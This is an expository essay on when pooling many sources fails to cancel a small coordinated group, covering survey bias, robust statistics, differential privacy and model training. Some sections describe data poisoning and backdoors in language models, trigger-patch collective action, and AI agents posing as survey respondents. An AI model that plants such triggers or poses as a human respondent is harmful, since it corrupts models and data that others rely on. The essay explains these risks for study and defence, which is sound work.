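# When averaging over many sources fails to wash out a minority signal

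## What averaging does to a small group's contribution

Pooling many unreliable sources is a standard way to get a reliable answer. A laboratory averages repeated measurements, a polling firm asks a thousand people how they will vote, and a company trains a chatbot on a large part of the public web. Many people believe that the rest of the pool will cancel whatever a few contributors get wrong or slip in on purpose, so one voice in a million cannot matter. This is true in some cases and badly wrong in others. The blogger Scott Alexander applies the idea to his own essays in *Writing For The AIs*, which asks whether they could influence future AI systems. If an AI takes a weighted average of everything people have written about religion, his contribution is "a drop in the ocean". Whether a small group changes the result depends on its size, whether its members push the result in the same direction,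 and the rule that turns the pool into a result.

A *source* is one contributor to a pool, such as a measurement, voter, author, document or annotator (someone who labels or rates data for a living). An *aggregator* is any rule that turns many sources into one result, such as a mean, a median, a vote or a trained model. A *minority signal* is a pattern that only a small part of the sources carry, and it *washes out* if its effect on the result shrinks towards zero as the pool grows. The size of the group carrying the signal can be measured by its *share*, the fraction of all sources in the group, or its *count*, the number of sources in the group. People often confuse the two. A count of ten thousand people is a 1% share of a pool of one million, but a 0.01% share of a pool of one hundred million.

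### Shift against noise

Suppose that most sources report values scattered around a true value μ, with standard deviation σ (roughly, the typical distance of one report from the centre). A share e of them report values scattered in the same way around μ + d instead. The mean of the pool then settles on

(1 − e)μ + e(μ + d) = μ + ed.

A minority moves the mean by its share of the sources times its shift. This product doesn't depend on the number of sources, so a given share and shift have the same effect in a pool of a hundred or a billion.

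Random noise, by contrast, shrinks as more sources are averaged. If the sources' errors are independent and each has variance σ², their sum has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the mean divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The typical random error of the mean is therefore σ/√n, so averaging a hundred times as many sources cuts it to a tenth.

Take e = 1%, d = 10 and σ = 10. (Mixing the two groups also widens the overall spread a little, from 10 to about 10.05, which makes no difference here.)

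| Sources (n) | Shift (e × d) | Noise (σ/√n) | Shift ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |

The shift is undetectable with a hundred sources but ten times the noise with a million. An analyst with a million sources who treats σ/√n as the whole uncertainty will be very confident of a slightly wrong number. *Meng's Big Data Paradox and the Recent Twitter Poll*, a blog post hosted at Stanford, describes how enthusiasts for large datasets dismiss such worries with a vague appeal to the law of large numbers, the theorem that the mean of many independent draws approaches its expected value. The theorem is correct, but the expected value here is μ + ed, so the mean approaches that, not μ.

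A shift of 0.1 is small beside individual differences of 10, and for many purposes it would do no harm. The everyday belief that averaging washes out a minority signal is also right when the number of sources carrying the signal is fixed. If k stays the same as the pool grows, the shift is kd/n, which falls faster than the noise in the mean. With the numbers above, one source in a million moves the mean by 0.00001, a thousandth of the noise. For the shift to keep pace with the noise, k has to grow as the square root of n. With σ = d, a shift equal to the noise takes 1,000 sources in a million, or 0.1%.

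All of this assumes that the members of the minority push the average in the same direction. If half of them err by +d and half by −d, their errors cancel. If 10,000 sources independently err by +d or −d at random, their errors typically sum to about 100d in size, compared with 10,000d if they all err upwards. Sources are *coordinated* when they push the same way by agreement or from a common cause, so that their contributions add up. For example, a hundred laboratories can be coordinated without any agreement if they all bought the same badly calibrated instrument from one supplier.

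### The same arithmetic in surveys

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, ran one questionnaire on seven online platforms and used tests to flag answers that might have come from AI programs posing as people. The last item asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. On the worst platform, 41% of responses failed a test, and the mean rating was 2.33. Without the flagged responses it was 1.22, no longer significantly different from the rating people gave in person. The drop of 1.11 equals the flagged share, 0.41, times the gap of about 2.7 points between flagged and unflagged answers. Some of the flagged respondents may have been people who pasted in text, and 41% is not a small group. On the best platform, where 6% failed, the same gap would move the mean by only about 0.16. On either platform, recruiting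 more people from the same panel would not reduce the shift if the same share of them were bots.

The best-known treatment of the problem concerns people who fail to answer. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of any sample mean is exactly the product of three factors:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is again the spread of the quantity being measured, and ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the whole population between being in the sample and having a high value. Random sampling keeps ρ very close to zero. Meng estimated it at about −0.005 for Trump voters in a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, meaning that they were very slightly less likely to appear in the data and report their support for him.

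In a sample of 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, the formula turns even that small correlation into an error of 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of 400 people has a typical error of the same size. The textbook noise formula gives an error of only about 0.03 points for 2.3 million people. Meng named this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Trump voters were not a small minority, and the error came from their underrepresentation in the sample rather than from a contribution they made to it. But the case still shows that a slight bias shared across sources, too small to see in any one of them, can dominate the error of a very large pool.

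The lean persisted in 2024. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the analysis on the 60,000 respondents of that year's Cooperative Election Study, whose organisers pick each respondent to resemble a person drawn from census data. Among people who had actually voted, the correlation for Trump was −0.0030, the same order of magnitude as in 2016. Chooi also calculated, for each state, the size of random sample that would give an error as large as the one observed. It was 19 for Texas, which had 4,222 respondents, and 17 for Wyoming, which had 88, so having 48 times as many respondents was equivalent to adding only two people to a random sample.

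More respondents did not help, but Chooi used outside knowledge to cut the typical error in Trump's state vote shares from 13 points to 5 by subtracting the bias measured in 2016. The correction worked because the bias had barely changed in eight years, which nobody could have been sure of before the election.

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) applied Meng's framework to two very large surveys on COVID-19 vaccination. Both overstated uptake by double digits, while a poll of about 1,000 people per wave that took more care to avoid selection bias was far less biased. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply, fairly objects that no single number sums up how good a survey is for every purpose. For deciding where to send resources, it puts the effective sample at thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week. The arithmetic supports this objection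 when the bias is steady. If the same shift ed is in this week's mean and last week's, it disappears from the difference between them, so a steady minority signal distorts levels much more than trends or comparisons.

However, a small number of answers can matter when a result is used to pick a winner and the race is close. According to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), the political scientist Sean Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 AI-written answers, at five cents each, could have changed the forecast winner in seven big national polls ahead of the 2024 US election. For example, in a poll of 1,500 people, a candidate who leads by one point has 15 more supporters than the rival, so 16 fake answers for the rival reverse the order. They move each candidate's percentage by about half a point. A one-point lead is well within such a poll's random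 error, so the sample could barely support naming a leader even before the fake answers were added.

### Errors that scatter and errors that agree

Means suit quantities. Where the sources choose among separate answers, what matters is how many of the mistaken ones choose the *same* answer, and the usual measure of this is entropy, which goes back to Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. UPC's *Information & Entropy*, a set of university lecture notes, explains it as the average uncertainty of an outcome. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

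H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ,

measured in bits. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin toss has 1, and a choice among eight equally likely answers has 3.

If 1,000 people do a hard multiplication and only 300 get it right, the right answer can still win a vote. If the 700 errors are spread evenly over 50 different numbers, each wrong number gets 14 votes and the right one wins easily. The entropy of the errors is then about 5.6 bits. But if 301 of the 700 forget to carry the same digit and write down the same wrong number, the right answer loses. The error rate is 70% in both cases, but the entropy of the errors differs, and the result of a vote is very sensitive to that entropy.

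A *low-entropy signal* hardly varies in form from one instance to the next. An example is a slogan that people repeat word for word, as opposed to the same opinion phrased in many different ways. Entropy is separate from truth. Correct answers to a sum also have very low entropy, which is why they prevail over scattered mistakes. The distinction seems to matter for language models as well as for votes. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) found that the largest of a set of small models favoured correct solutions over random errors, but not over a coherent false rule.

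### How a language model pools its sources

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It uses a neural network, a web of simple computing units joined by connections with adjustable strengths called weights. During training, the model predicts the next token of some real text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. *Pretraining* repeats this process over a large amount of text from books, websites and scientific papers. Aalto University's *Pre-training and Fine-tuning* gives a range of "hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens".

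Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text, and *post-training* turns that model into an assistant. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, developers train the base model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The rewards may come from human judgments, or from automatic checks where a task has a right answer, as in mathematics.

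*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that Olmo 3, a model whose training data are public, was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, with smaller specialised stages after that. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 45 billion tokens in the post-training of the Olmo 3 family, which is less than 1% of the total. An author whose collected works ran to a million tokens would supply about one part in six million of the pretraining text.

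Unlike a mean, which is a single number, a trained model gives a different prediction for each text it receives. A minority signal can therefore be absent from nearly everything the model writes and still appear in particular circumstances. Security researchers study an extreme case called a *backdoor*, a behaviour that a model shows only when a certain cue, the *trigger*, is present in the input. *Backdoor pattern*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, gives an example from image recognition in which an attacker tampers with the training data so that adding a small square of white pixels to any picture produces the label the attacker wants. In a language model, the trigger may be an odd phrase, and the behaviour may be gibberish or compliance with a harmful request. Ordinary tests can easily miss the backdoor because their inputs do not contain the phrase.

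Backdoors also show why share of the data and number of documents need separate names. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), earlier work on pretraining assumed an attacker who controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a corpus of Olmo 3's size, that is 5.9 billion tokens, far more than most attackers could plant. If a fixed number of documents is enough, an attacker doesn't need to plant more as the corpus grows.

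There are three positions on when a minority signal washes out. The first is that having many sources is enough, because independent errors cancel. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result, shows that a majority vote is almost always right when there are many independent voters, each slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Many statisticians would reply that adding sources doesn't correct a one-sided shift but that using a better rule than the mean helps, since a median barely moves when a few sources report wild values. The third, more pessimistic position is that some signals survive both remedies because they are coordinated or *distinctive*, meaning that they rarely or never occur in the other sources and so have little to cancel them. The three positions disagree about matters of fact: whether errors in real pools scatter or agree, whether the minority's share or its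 count decides the outcome, and whether every source carries the same weight.

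## The case that large numbers drown a minority

The view that large numbers are enough to drown a minority rests on some of the oldest theorems in probability. The first is the law of large numbers, which Jacob Bernoulli proved for yes-or-no events in a book published in 1713. The modern form covers independent draws from one distribution with mean μ. For any margin t > 0, the probability that the average of n draws misses μ by more than t goes to zero as n grows.

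If the draws have a finite variance σ², the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, by which the probability that a quantity lies more than t from its expected value is at most its variance divided by t². The variance of the average is σ²/n, as before, so the probability that the average lies more than t from its expected value is at most σ²/(nt²). For any fixed t, this bound approaches zero as n grows.

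Chebyshev's bound shrinks rather slowly. A much faster one applies when every source has to answer between fixed limits a and b, as on a rating scale. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives it for a sum of independent values, and dividing by n turns it into a bound for their average:

P(|average − expected value| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²/(b − a)²).

Suppose each source answers yes or no, scored 1 or 0. The chance that the average misses its expected value by a percentage point or more is at most 27% with 10,000 sources, and at most about four in a billion with 100,000.

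Hoeffding's bound doesn't require the sources to have the same distribution, so it also covers a pool with a one-sided minority. Adding more sources averages out the noise, but the average stays off by the minority's share of the pool times its shift, an error that fades only if the share shrinks. People who think large numbers are enough can accept this, because the worry is usually about a handful of people in an enormous pool, where their share is tiny.

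When the minority is a handful of people, the argument needs no probability. The average is (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n. If one source changes its answer from x to x′, the average changes by (x′ − x)/n, which is at most (b − a)/n in size when all answers lie between a and b. If a million people rate a film from one to five stars, one person can move the average by at most 0.000004 of a star. This holds even for a liar who has seen all the other ratings and picks the most damaging reply. A hundred such liars can move it by at most 0.0004 of a star. Alexander's "drop in the ocean" applies this bound to one author's writing.

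### Votes and guesses

Large numbers can do even better in a vote. Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, applies to a group choosing by majority between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out its assumptions: each voter has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under those conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1.

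Two additional voters can change the majority's verdict only if it was decided by one vote and they both vote against it. If each voter is right with probability p = 0.6, the pair is 1.5 times as likely to correct a wrong verdict as to overturn a right one (the ratio is p to 1 − p), so each added pair slightly raises the chance that the majority is right.

With 101 voters, the majority is right if at least 51 of them are, which has probability

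Σ C(101, j) × 0.6ʲ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ʲ, summed from j = 51 to 101,

where C(101, j) counts the ways to choose j voters out of 101. The sum is about 0.98. One voter alone is right 60% of the time and a group of 11 about 75% of the time, while a group of 1,001 goes wrong less than once in a billion votes.

Suppose a share s of the voters always choose the wrong option, and each of the others is right with probability p. The expected share of correct votes is then p(1 − s), which is above one half as long as s is below 1 − 1/(2p). For p = 0.6 this limit is one sixth. With 10 such voters among 101, the majority is still right about 81% of the time, and with 100 among 1,001, it is right 99.7% of the time. Because a majority vote records only which side won, the bloc affects the result less as the number of voters grows, even though its share stays at about a tenth. An average would keep about a tenth of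 the bloc's shift however many voters there were.

The theorem is less convincing as a description of real electorates. Voters who share evidence, language and habits of thought tend to be wrong together. This is one reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects as untenable the conclusion that huge groups are infallible. It describes the weaker claim, that larger groups do better than smaller ones, as more plausible.

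The favourite illustration of the wisdom of crowds is a contest that the statistician Francis Galton described in 1907. Visitors to a livestock show in the west of England paid sixpence to guess how much an ox would weigh once it had been slaughtered and dressed. Galton borrowed the cards, threw out 13 that were defective or illegible, and analysed the other 787. He reported a median guess of 1,207 pounds and a true weight of 1,198. When a reader asked for the mean, he gave it as 1,197.

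Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's papers and corrected two of his figures. The median guess was 1,208 pounds and the ox weighed 1,197, so the mean guess was exactly right. One contestant guessed the exact weight, 352 guessed too low and 434 too high, but the low guesses were further out on average, so the errors cancelled. Trimming extreme guesses equally from both ends, a common precaution, would have made the estimate worse.

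The exact hit was partly luck. The guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds, so random error would typically put the mean of 787 guesses off by about 2.2 pounds. The contestants also had good reason to be careful, since many were butchers or farmers, there were prizes, and Galton thought the fee "deterred practical joking". Still, a joker who guessed 787 pounds too high would have moved the mean by only one pound.

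### A guarantee that no one source matters

Computer scientists have made this kind of insensitivity a property that engineers can build into a system and prove. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes *differential privacy* as a promise from whoever holds a dataset to each person in it: "You will not be affected, adversely or otherwise" by letting researchers use your data. The holder keeps the promise by adding randomness to the analysis, so that nobody can tell from the result whether a given person took part.

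Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2026), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, give the standard definition. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, let M be the randomised analysis, and let S be any set of possible results. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such D, D′ and S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here e is the constant 2.718…, not the minority's share, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, adding or changing one person's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely.

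The more sources an average has, the less accuracy it loses by keeping this promise to hide each one. A standard method adds random noise whose typical size is the most that one source can move the average, divided by ε. For the million film ratings and ε = 0.1, that is 0.000004/0.1, or 0.00004 of a star. With a hundred ratings, the same promise would need noise of 0.4 of a star.

Differential privacy hides what depends on one person's record but preserves patterns that many records share. Dwork and Roth give the example of a medical study showing that smoking causes cancer. An insurer may then raise a smoker's premiums, but it would have done so whether or not that smoker had been in the study. The number of people who carry a minority signal therefore affects whether it survives.

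The formula shows how the guarantee weakens for a group. Take δ as zero and change k records one at a time, which gives a chain of datasets D₀, D₁, …, Dₖ, each differing from the next in one record. Every step allows a factor of e^ε, so

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[M(Dₖ) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1, the factor is 1.1 for one person, 2.7 for ten and about 22,000 for a hundred. In the film example, a thousand people who switch from one star to five raise the average by 0.004, which is a hundred times the typical noise.

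When δ is above zero, the group's δ also grows with the group's size, k. Vadhan (2017), in *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy*, gives it as k × e^(kε) × δ and adds that 1/(e^ε − 1) can replace the leading k.

Google has trained a language model under such a guarantee. The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with one billion parameters (weights), pretrained on the same mixture of data as the company's Gemma 2 models. The product page, Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma*, gives ε as at most 2 and δ as at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence (one stretch of training text). One sequence can therefore make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the tiny δ. If ε and δ are at those limits, Vadhan's second formula puts the extra allowance at about 0.46 for twelve sequences and above 1 for thirteen. Since no probability exceeds 1, the formula sets no limit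 for thirteen or more. The definition still sets a weak limit, because it also applies to the chance that an outcome does not happen. An outcome that was impossible without the thirteen sequences could have a probability of up to about 93% with them. These limits cover the worst conceivable case, so they don't show that thirteen sequences could steer the model, and the sequences' real influence may be negligible. But an author with hundreds of pages in the training data can't rely on the guarantee to show that those pages had no effect.

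### A group against the noise

Solanki and colleagues tested *algorithmic collective action* against a private model. In this kind of action, people agree to alter the data they give a company so that its model learns something they want. For example, job applicants might all put the same odd mark in their résumés, hoping that a screening program will link the mark to a desirable skill. The technique is close to planting a backdoor, though the motive may be benign.

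Private training of a neural network usually works by changing each training step. For every example in a batch, the algorithm computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment based on that example. It shortens any gradient that exceeds a set maximum length, which limits the influence of each example just as the ends of a rating scale limit the influence of each rating. It then sums the gradients, adds random noise, divides by the number of examples and adjusts the weights.

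Solanki and colleagues proved a lower bound on the group's success, which they measured by how close the model ends up to the one the group wants. A larger group raises the bound and more privacy noise lowers it. A lower bound can fall without success falling, so the experiments are stronger evidence here. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the group altered a patch of pixels in the corner of its pictures and relabelled all those pictures "ship". The attempt succeeded if the trained model then labelled other pictures "ship" when they had the same patch. The researchers ran similar tests on handwritten digits, résumés and bank marketing records.

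On all four datasets, stricter privacy raised the share of the data that the group needed for near-perfect success. This supports the view that large numbers can drown a minority, since noise and a cap on each source's influence make it harder for a small group to succeed. But stricter privacy also made the models less accurate. With the middle of three settings for the gradient limit, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86% without privacy to 61% at ε = 15 and 44% at ε = 1. For the résumés it fell from 96% to 86%. Solanki and colleagues conclude that a company can't use privacy to shut out a sizeable group without making its own model uncompetitive.

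### What training does to a small group

A model trained without any privacy protection can also neglect a minority. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Bolte and colleagues, 2025) studies how this happens. Training adjusts the model to reduce a *loss*, a measure of how badly its predictions fit the data. The paper splits the total loss into a majority part L₁ and a minority part L₀, each a sum over its own examples divided by the size of the whole dataset.

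A model with one adjustable weight w shows how a majority can limit a minority's influence. Let the majority's loss be (λ/2)(w − a)², which is lowest at w = a and has curvature λ. Suppose the slope of the minority's loss never exceeds τ in size. The two slopes cancel at the minimum of the total loss, so λ|w − a| is at most τ there. The combined solution therefore lies within τ/λ of a, the solution for the majority alone.

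Real networks have many weights and many *critical points*, where the loss is momentarily flat in every direction. For these, Bachoc and colleagues proved a similar result under four assumptions (λ is δ in their notation):

- Both losses are smooth, and their curvature changes at a rate of at most M as the weights change.
- Wherever the majority's slope is c or less, its loss has a curvature of at least λ, upwards or downwards, in every principal direction.
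- The slope and curvature of the minority's loss are at most τ everywhere.
- τ is smaller than c/2, λ/8 and λ²/(32M).

The critical points of the majority's loss then pair one-to-one with those of the total loss, and the two points in each pair are at most 4τ/λ apart. Bachoc and colleagues call the majority's point in each pair a stereotypical predictor.

τ depends on the minority's share. If no single example contributes a slope or curvature above some limit G, then τ can be set to the minority's share times G, and the distance is at most 4 × share × G/λ. This bound is much like the share times the shift in an ordinary mean. It goes to zero if the share does, but if the share stays constant, so does the bound, however large the dataset grows.

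The second assumption is the hardest to satisfy, because a network's loss can be almost flat in some directions. Bachoc and colleagues point out that adding almost any small quadratic penalty on the weights rules out completely flat critical points. But λ could still be small, and because the last assumption contains λ², the minority's part of the loss would then have to be far smaller still.

They also explain why training is slow to respond to the minority. The direction that reduces the total loss also reduces the majority's loss, except within a distance of 2τ/λ from the majority's critical points. Training on everyone therefore serves the majority for most of the run. The minority may also improve during that time if it happens to need the same changes. Where it needs different changes, it determines the direction only near the end.

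The experiments fit this account. In one, Bachoc and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, on the majority alone, then continued training it on the full dataset, in which the minority made up about 3%. The weights moved by only 0.6% of their overall size, but this took an average of 469 epochs, or passes through the data.

Another experiment cut one of CIFAR-10's ten classes from 5,000 pictures to 50, about 0.1% of the training set. ResNet-18's accuracy on that class stayed near zero for about 60 epochs, and the network took almost four times as long to reach 90% accuracy on it as to reach 90% overall. This ratio ranged from five and a half for the smallest network tested to about two and a half for the largest. In census data where women with high incomes made up 3% of the training set, a network took about five times as long to reach 90% accuracy on them as to reach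 it overall.

A developer who stops when the overall score looks good could therefore release a model that has learned almost nothing about the minority. However, the networks did eventually learn the rare class, so the 45,000 other pictures delayed the influence of the 50 from the rare class but did not cancel it. These accuracies are for the training pictures, so they show when a network fitted the minority's examples but not how well it would do on new ones.

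A language model might miss a rare fact or flatten an uncommon opinion for the same reason. These experiments can't settle that because they used classifiers with at most 42 million parameters. Krestnikov's small language models, which favoured correct solutions over random errors, are more direct evidence that training can suppress a scattered minority. Private training can make the problem worse. Solanki and colleagues cite earlier work in which it reduced accuracy for minority groups, which is plausible when added noise obscures a rare group's few examples.

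### What the case assumes

The case as a whole depends on four assumptions, though no single theorem needs all of them.

The law of large numbers in the form given above, Hoeffding's bound and Condorcet's theorem all require the sources' errors to be independent. If the errors have a common cause, the noise may stop shrinking long before all the sources have been averaged. The (b − a)/n limit on how far one source can move the average holds without independence.

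For large numbers to drown a minority, each source's influence must be limited. Rating scales have a built-in limit and differentially private training imposes one, but Galton's ox-weighing contest had no limit on guesses. One entrant who added 787,000 pounds to a guess would have raised the mean of the 787 guesses by 1,000 pounds.

The sources must also count equally. If an aggregator gives one source a hundred times the usual weight, that source can move the average about a hundred times as far.

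Finally, the result that people use must be a single average or a single vote. A language model doesn't meet this condition because it gives a separate answer to every prompt, and a backdoor exploits this.

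## The case that a better rule than the mean is enough

Many statisticians accept pooling many sources but would replace the mean with another rule. If there is no limit on the values sources can report, the mean can fail even when every source is honest.

A lamp one metre from an endless straight wall spins and stops at a random angle facing the wall. The position of the light spot, measured from the point nearest the lamp, follows the *Cauchy distribution*. Half of the spots land within a metre of that point, but about one in 157 lands more than 100 metres away. These rare, enormous values keep the average from converging, and the average of n spots has exactly the same distribution as a single spot.

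For one spot X, the expected value of cos(tX) is exp(−|t|), and this function of t identifies the distribution. Dividing a spot by n changes the function to exp(−|t|/n). Adding n independent spots multiplies n such factors together, which gives exp(−|t|) again, so the average has the same distribution as a single spot. The law of large numbers doesn't apply, because the distribution has no mean. The median does converge on the centre, and with 10,000 spots it typically misses by 1.6 centimetres.

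A single bad source can also ruin a mean. In Galton's ox-weighing contest, one wild enough guess could have moved the mean by any amount, but it would have moved the median no further than the next guess in order.

The *breakdown point* of an estimate is the smallest share of bad sources that can push it arbitrarily far. *Short course on robust statistics* (Loh, 2025) gives it as 0 for the mean, since one bad source is enough however large the pool, and one half for the median. A trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the values at each end before averaging, has a breakdown point equal to that share. No sensible rule has a breakdown point above one half. If half of the sources report values near zero and half near a million, either half could be the bad one.

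### How far a minority can push the median

The breakdown point says when an estimate becomes worthless, but not how wrong it can be before that. For this, statisticians use a model that Peter Huber published in 1964. A share 1 − e of the pool follows the distribution F₀ that one wants to learn about, and the remaining share e, the *contamination*, follows any distribution H at all:

F = (1 − e)F₀ + eH.

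Suppose that F₀ is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The contamination does most harm to the median when all of it lies far out on one side, say the high side. Half of the pool lies below the median, and all of that half is then clean. Write Φ(z) for the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its centre. If the median has moved up by b, then (1 − e)Φ(b/σ) = 1/2, so

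b = σ × Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − e))).

This is 0.013σ for e = 1%, 0.14σ for 10% and 0.97σ for 40%, and it grows without limit as e approaches one half.

The median's shift is therefore bounded, unlike the mean's, but the bound does not depend on the number of sources, n. With a million sources, the median's random error is about 0.00125σ, while 10% contamination can shift the median by more than a hundred times that amount.

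Loh proves that no *translation-invariant* rule can remove this shift. A rule is translation-invariant if its result rises by five when all the sources raise their reports by five. With the clean centre at 0 and e = 10%, the clean sources below b = 0.14σ make up exactly half of the pool. An attacker can add contamination above b until the upper half of the pool mirrors the lower half, which is possible because the mirror image is nowhere lower than the clean curve. The pool is then symmetric around b, and the attacker could equally have built the same shape around −b. A translation-invariant rule has to give results 2b apart for these two pools. The truth is 0 in both, so the rule misses by b or more in at least one of them.

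Changing the rule also helps very little against a minority that leans only slightly. With a 1% share, a shift of 10 and a σ of 10 again, the mean moves by 0.1 and the median by about 0.086. The median protects against extreme values, but most of the minority's reports lie well inside the range of everyone else's.

When the data are clean and normal, the median needs about 57% more sources than the mean for the same accuracy. Huber's compromise between the two chooses the value t with the smallest total penalty. Each source's penalty is its squared distance from t up to some limit k, and beyond k it rises only in proportion to distance. Sources within k of t therefore count as they do in a mean, while more distant ones have no more influence than a source at distance k.

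### The problem returns in many dimensions

Suppose each source now reports a list of 10,000 numbers instead of one, such as the gradient for a network with 10,000 weights, and that each number from a clean source varies independently with standard deviation σ. One obvious rule is to take the median of each coordinate (each place in the list) separately. If 10% contamination shifts each median by 0.14σ, then by Pythagoras's theorem the list of medians lies √10,000 × 0.14σ = 14σ from the true centre.

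An attacker can do this without sending anything that looks extreme. If every bad source reports a value one σ too high in every coordinate, each is 100σ from the centre. Nearly every clean source is about as far away, because its random deviations across 10,000 coordinates add up to the same distance. A screen that rejects distant sources would therefore catch none of the bad ones. In this case the median does worse than the mean, which moves by 0.1σ in each coordinate, or 10σ overall.

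Other extensions of the median also have drawbacks. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, note that the error of the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the sources, can also grow with the square root of the number of dimensions. The Tukey median, which takes every direction in the data into account, avoids this growth, but computing it is intractable in general. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) describes "a striking tension between robustness and computational efficiency" as a long-standing problem in the field.

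### Finding the group by its variance

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, gave the first efficient algorithms for several basic problems of this kind whose error does not grow with the number of dimensions. The algorithms rely on the fact that bad sources must err in roughly the same direction to move the mean much, because errors in random directions mostly cancel. To move the mean by δ in one direction, a share e of the sources must lie about δ/e out in that direction on average. That adds at least about e × (δ/e)² = δ²/e to the variance in that direction, which is easy to measure.

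In the example, the bad sources all lie 100σ out along one diagonal. The clean sources have a variance of σ² along that diagonal, but the whole pool has a variance of about 900σ², so the bad sources are conspicuous as a group even though none of them looks odd individually.

The filtering algorithm works as follows:

1. Remove any source so far out that a clean one would almost never be there.
2. Find the direction in which the remaining sources vary most. (This is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, a table of how the coordinates vary together.)
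3. If the variance in that direction is close to what clean data would have, stop and return the mean of the remaining sources.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each source lies from the mean along that direction. Find a cutoff beyond which there are many more sources than a normal distribution allows, and remove everything beyond it.
5. Go back to step 2.

Step 4 removes some clean sources. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that a cutoff exists at which clean sources make up less than a third of those removed, so each round leaves the pool cleaner. The algorithm can leave many bad sources in the pool, because those that remain can no longer move the mean far.

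For normal data with a known variance, the final error is at most a constant times e√(log(1/e)) × σ, in any number of dimensions. At e = 10%, that is 0.15σ before the constant, compared with 14σ for the coordinate-by-coordinate median. If we know only that the variance in every direction is at most σ², the error is of order √e × σ, or 0.32σ before the constant. Diakonikolas and Kane show that, apart from constants, no method can do better for such broad families of distributions, so more data won't bring the error down to zero.

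This seems to me a real answer to the dimension problem, at least in theory.

However, the algorithm needs at least on the order of d/e² sources, where d is the number of dimensions. That is a million sources in the example, and a hundred billion for a network with a billion weights. The algorithm also depends on knowing how much clean sources should vary.

### Training with untrusted participants

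In distributed training, many participants each compute a gradient on their own data, and a server combines the gradients to adjust a shared model. Computer scientists call a participant *Byzantine* if it may send anything at all, whether through a fault or through malice. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no linear rule tolerates even one such participant. A linear rule multiplies each participant's vector Vᵢ by a fixed non-zero weight λᵢ and adds up the results. If the last participant wants the total to be U, it sends

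Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁)/λₙ.

To make a plain average of 100 participants' vectors equal U, the attacker sends 100U minus the sum of the other 99 vectors. The other contributions cancel, leaving U. This result doesn't apply to private training, because shortening long gradients makes the rule non-linear.

Two attackers can defeat a rule that instead picks the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One sends an enormous vector, which drags the mean towards it, and the other sends that mean, which the rule then selects. Blanchard and colleagues therefore proposed *Krum*, which scores each vector only on its distance to its nearest n − f − 2 neighbours, where f is the number of Byzantine participants to tolerate. The vector with the lowest score becomes the update. Krum's guarantee requires n to exceed 2f + 2 and the true gradient to be long compared with the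 noise, and the second condition is harder to satisfy in many dimensions.

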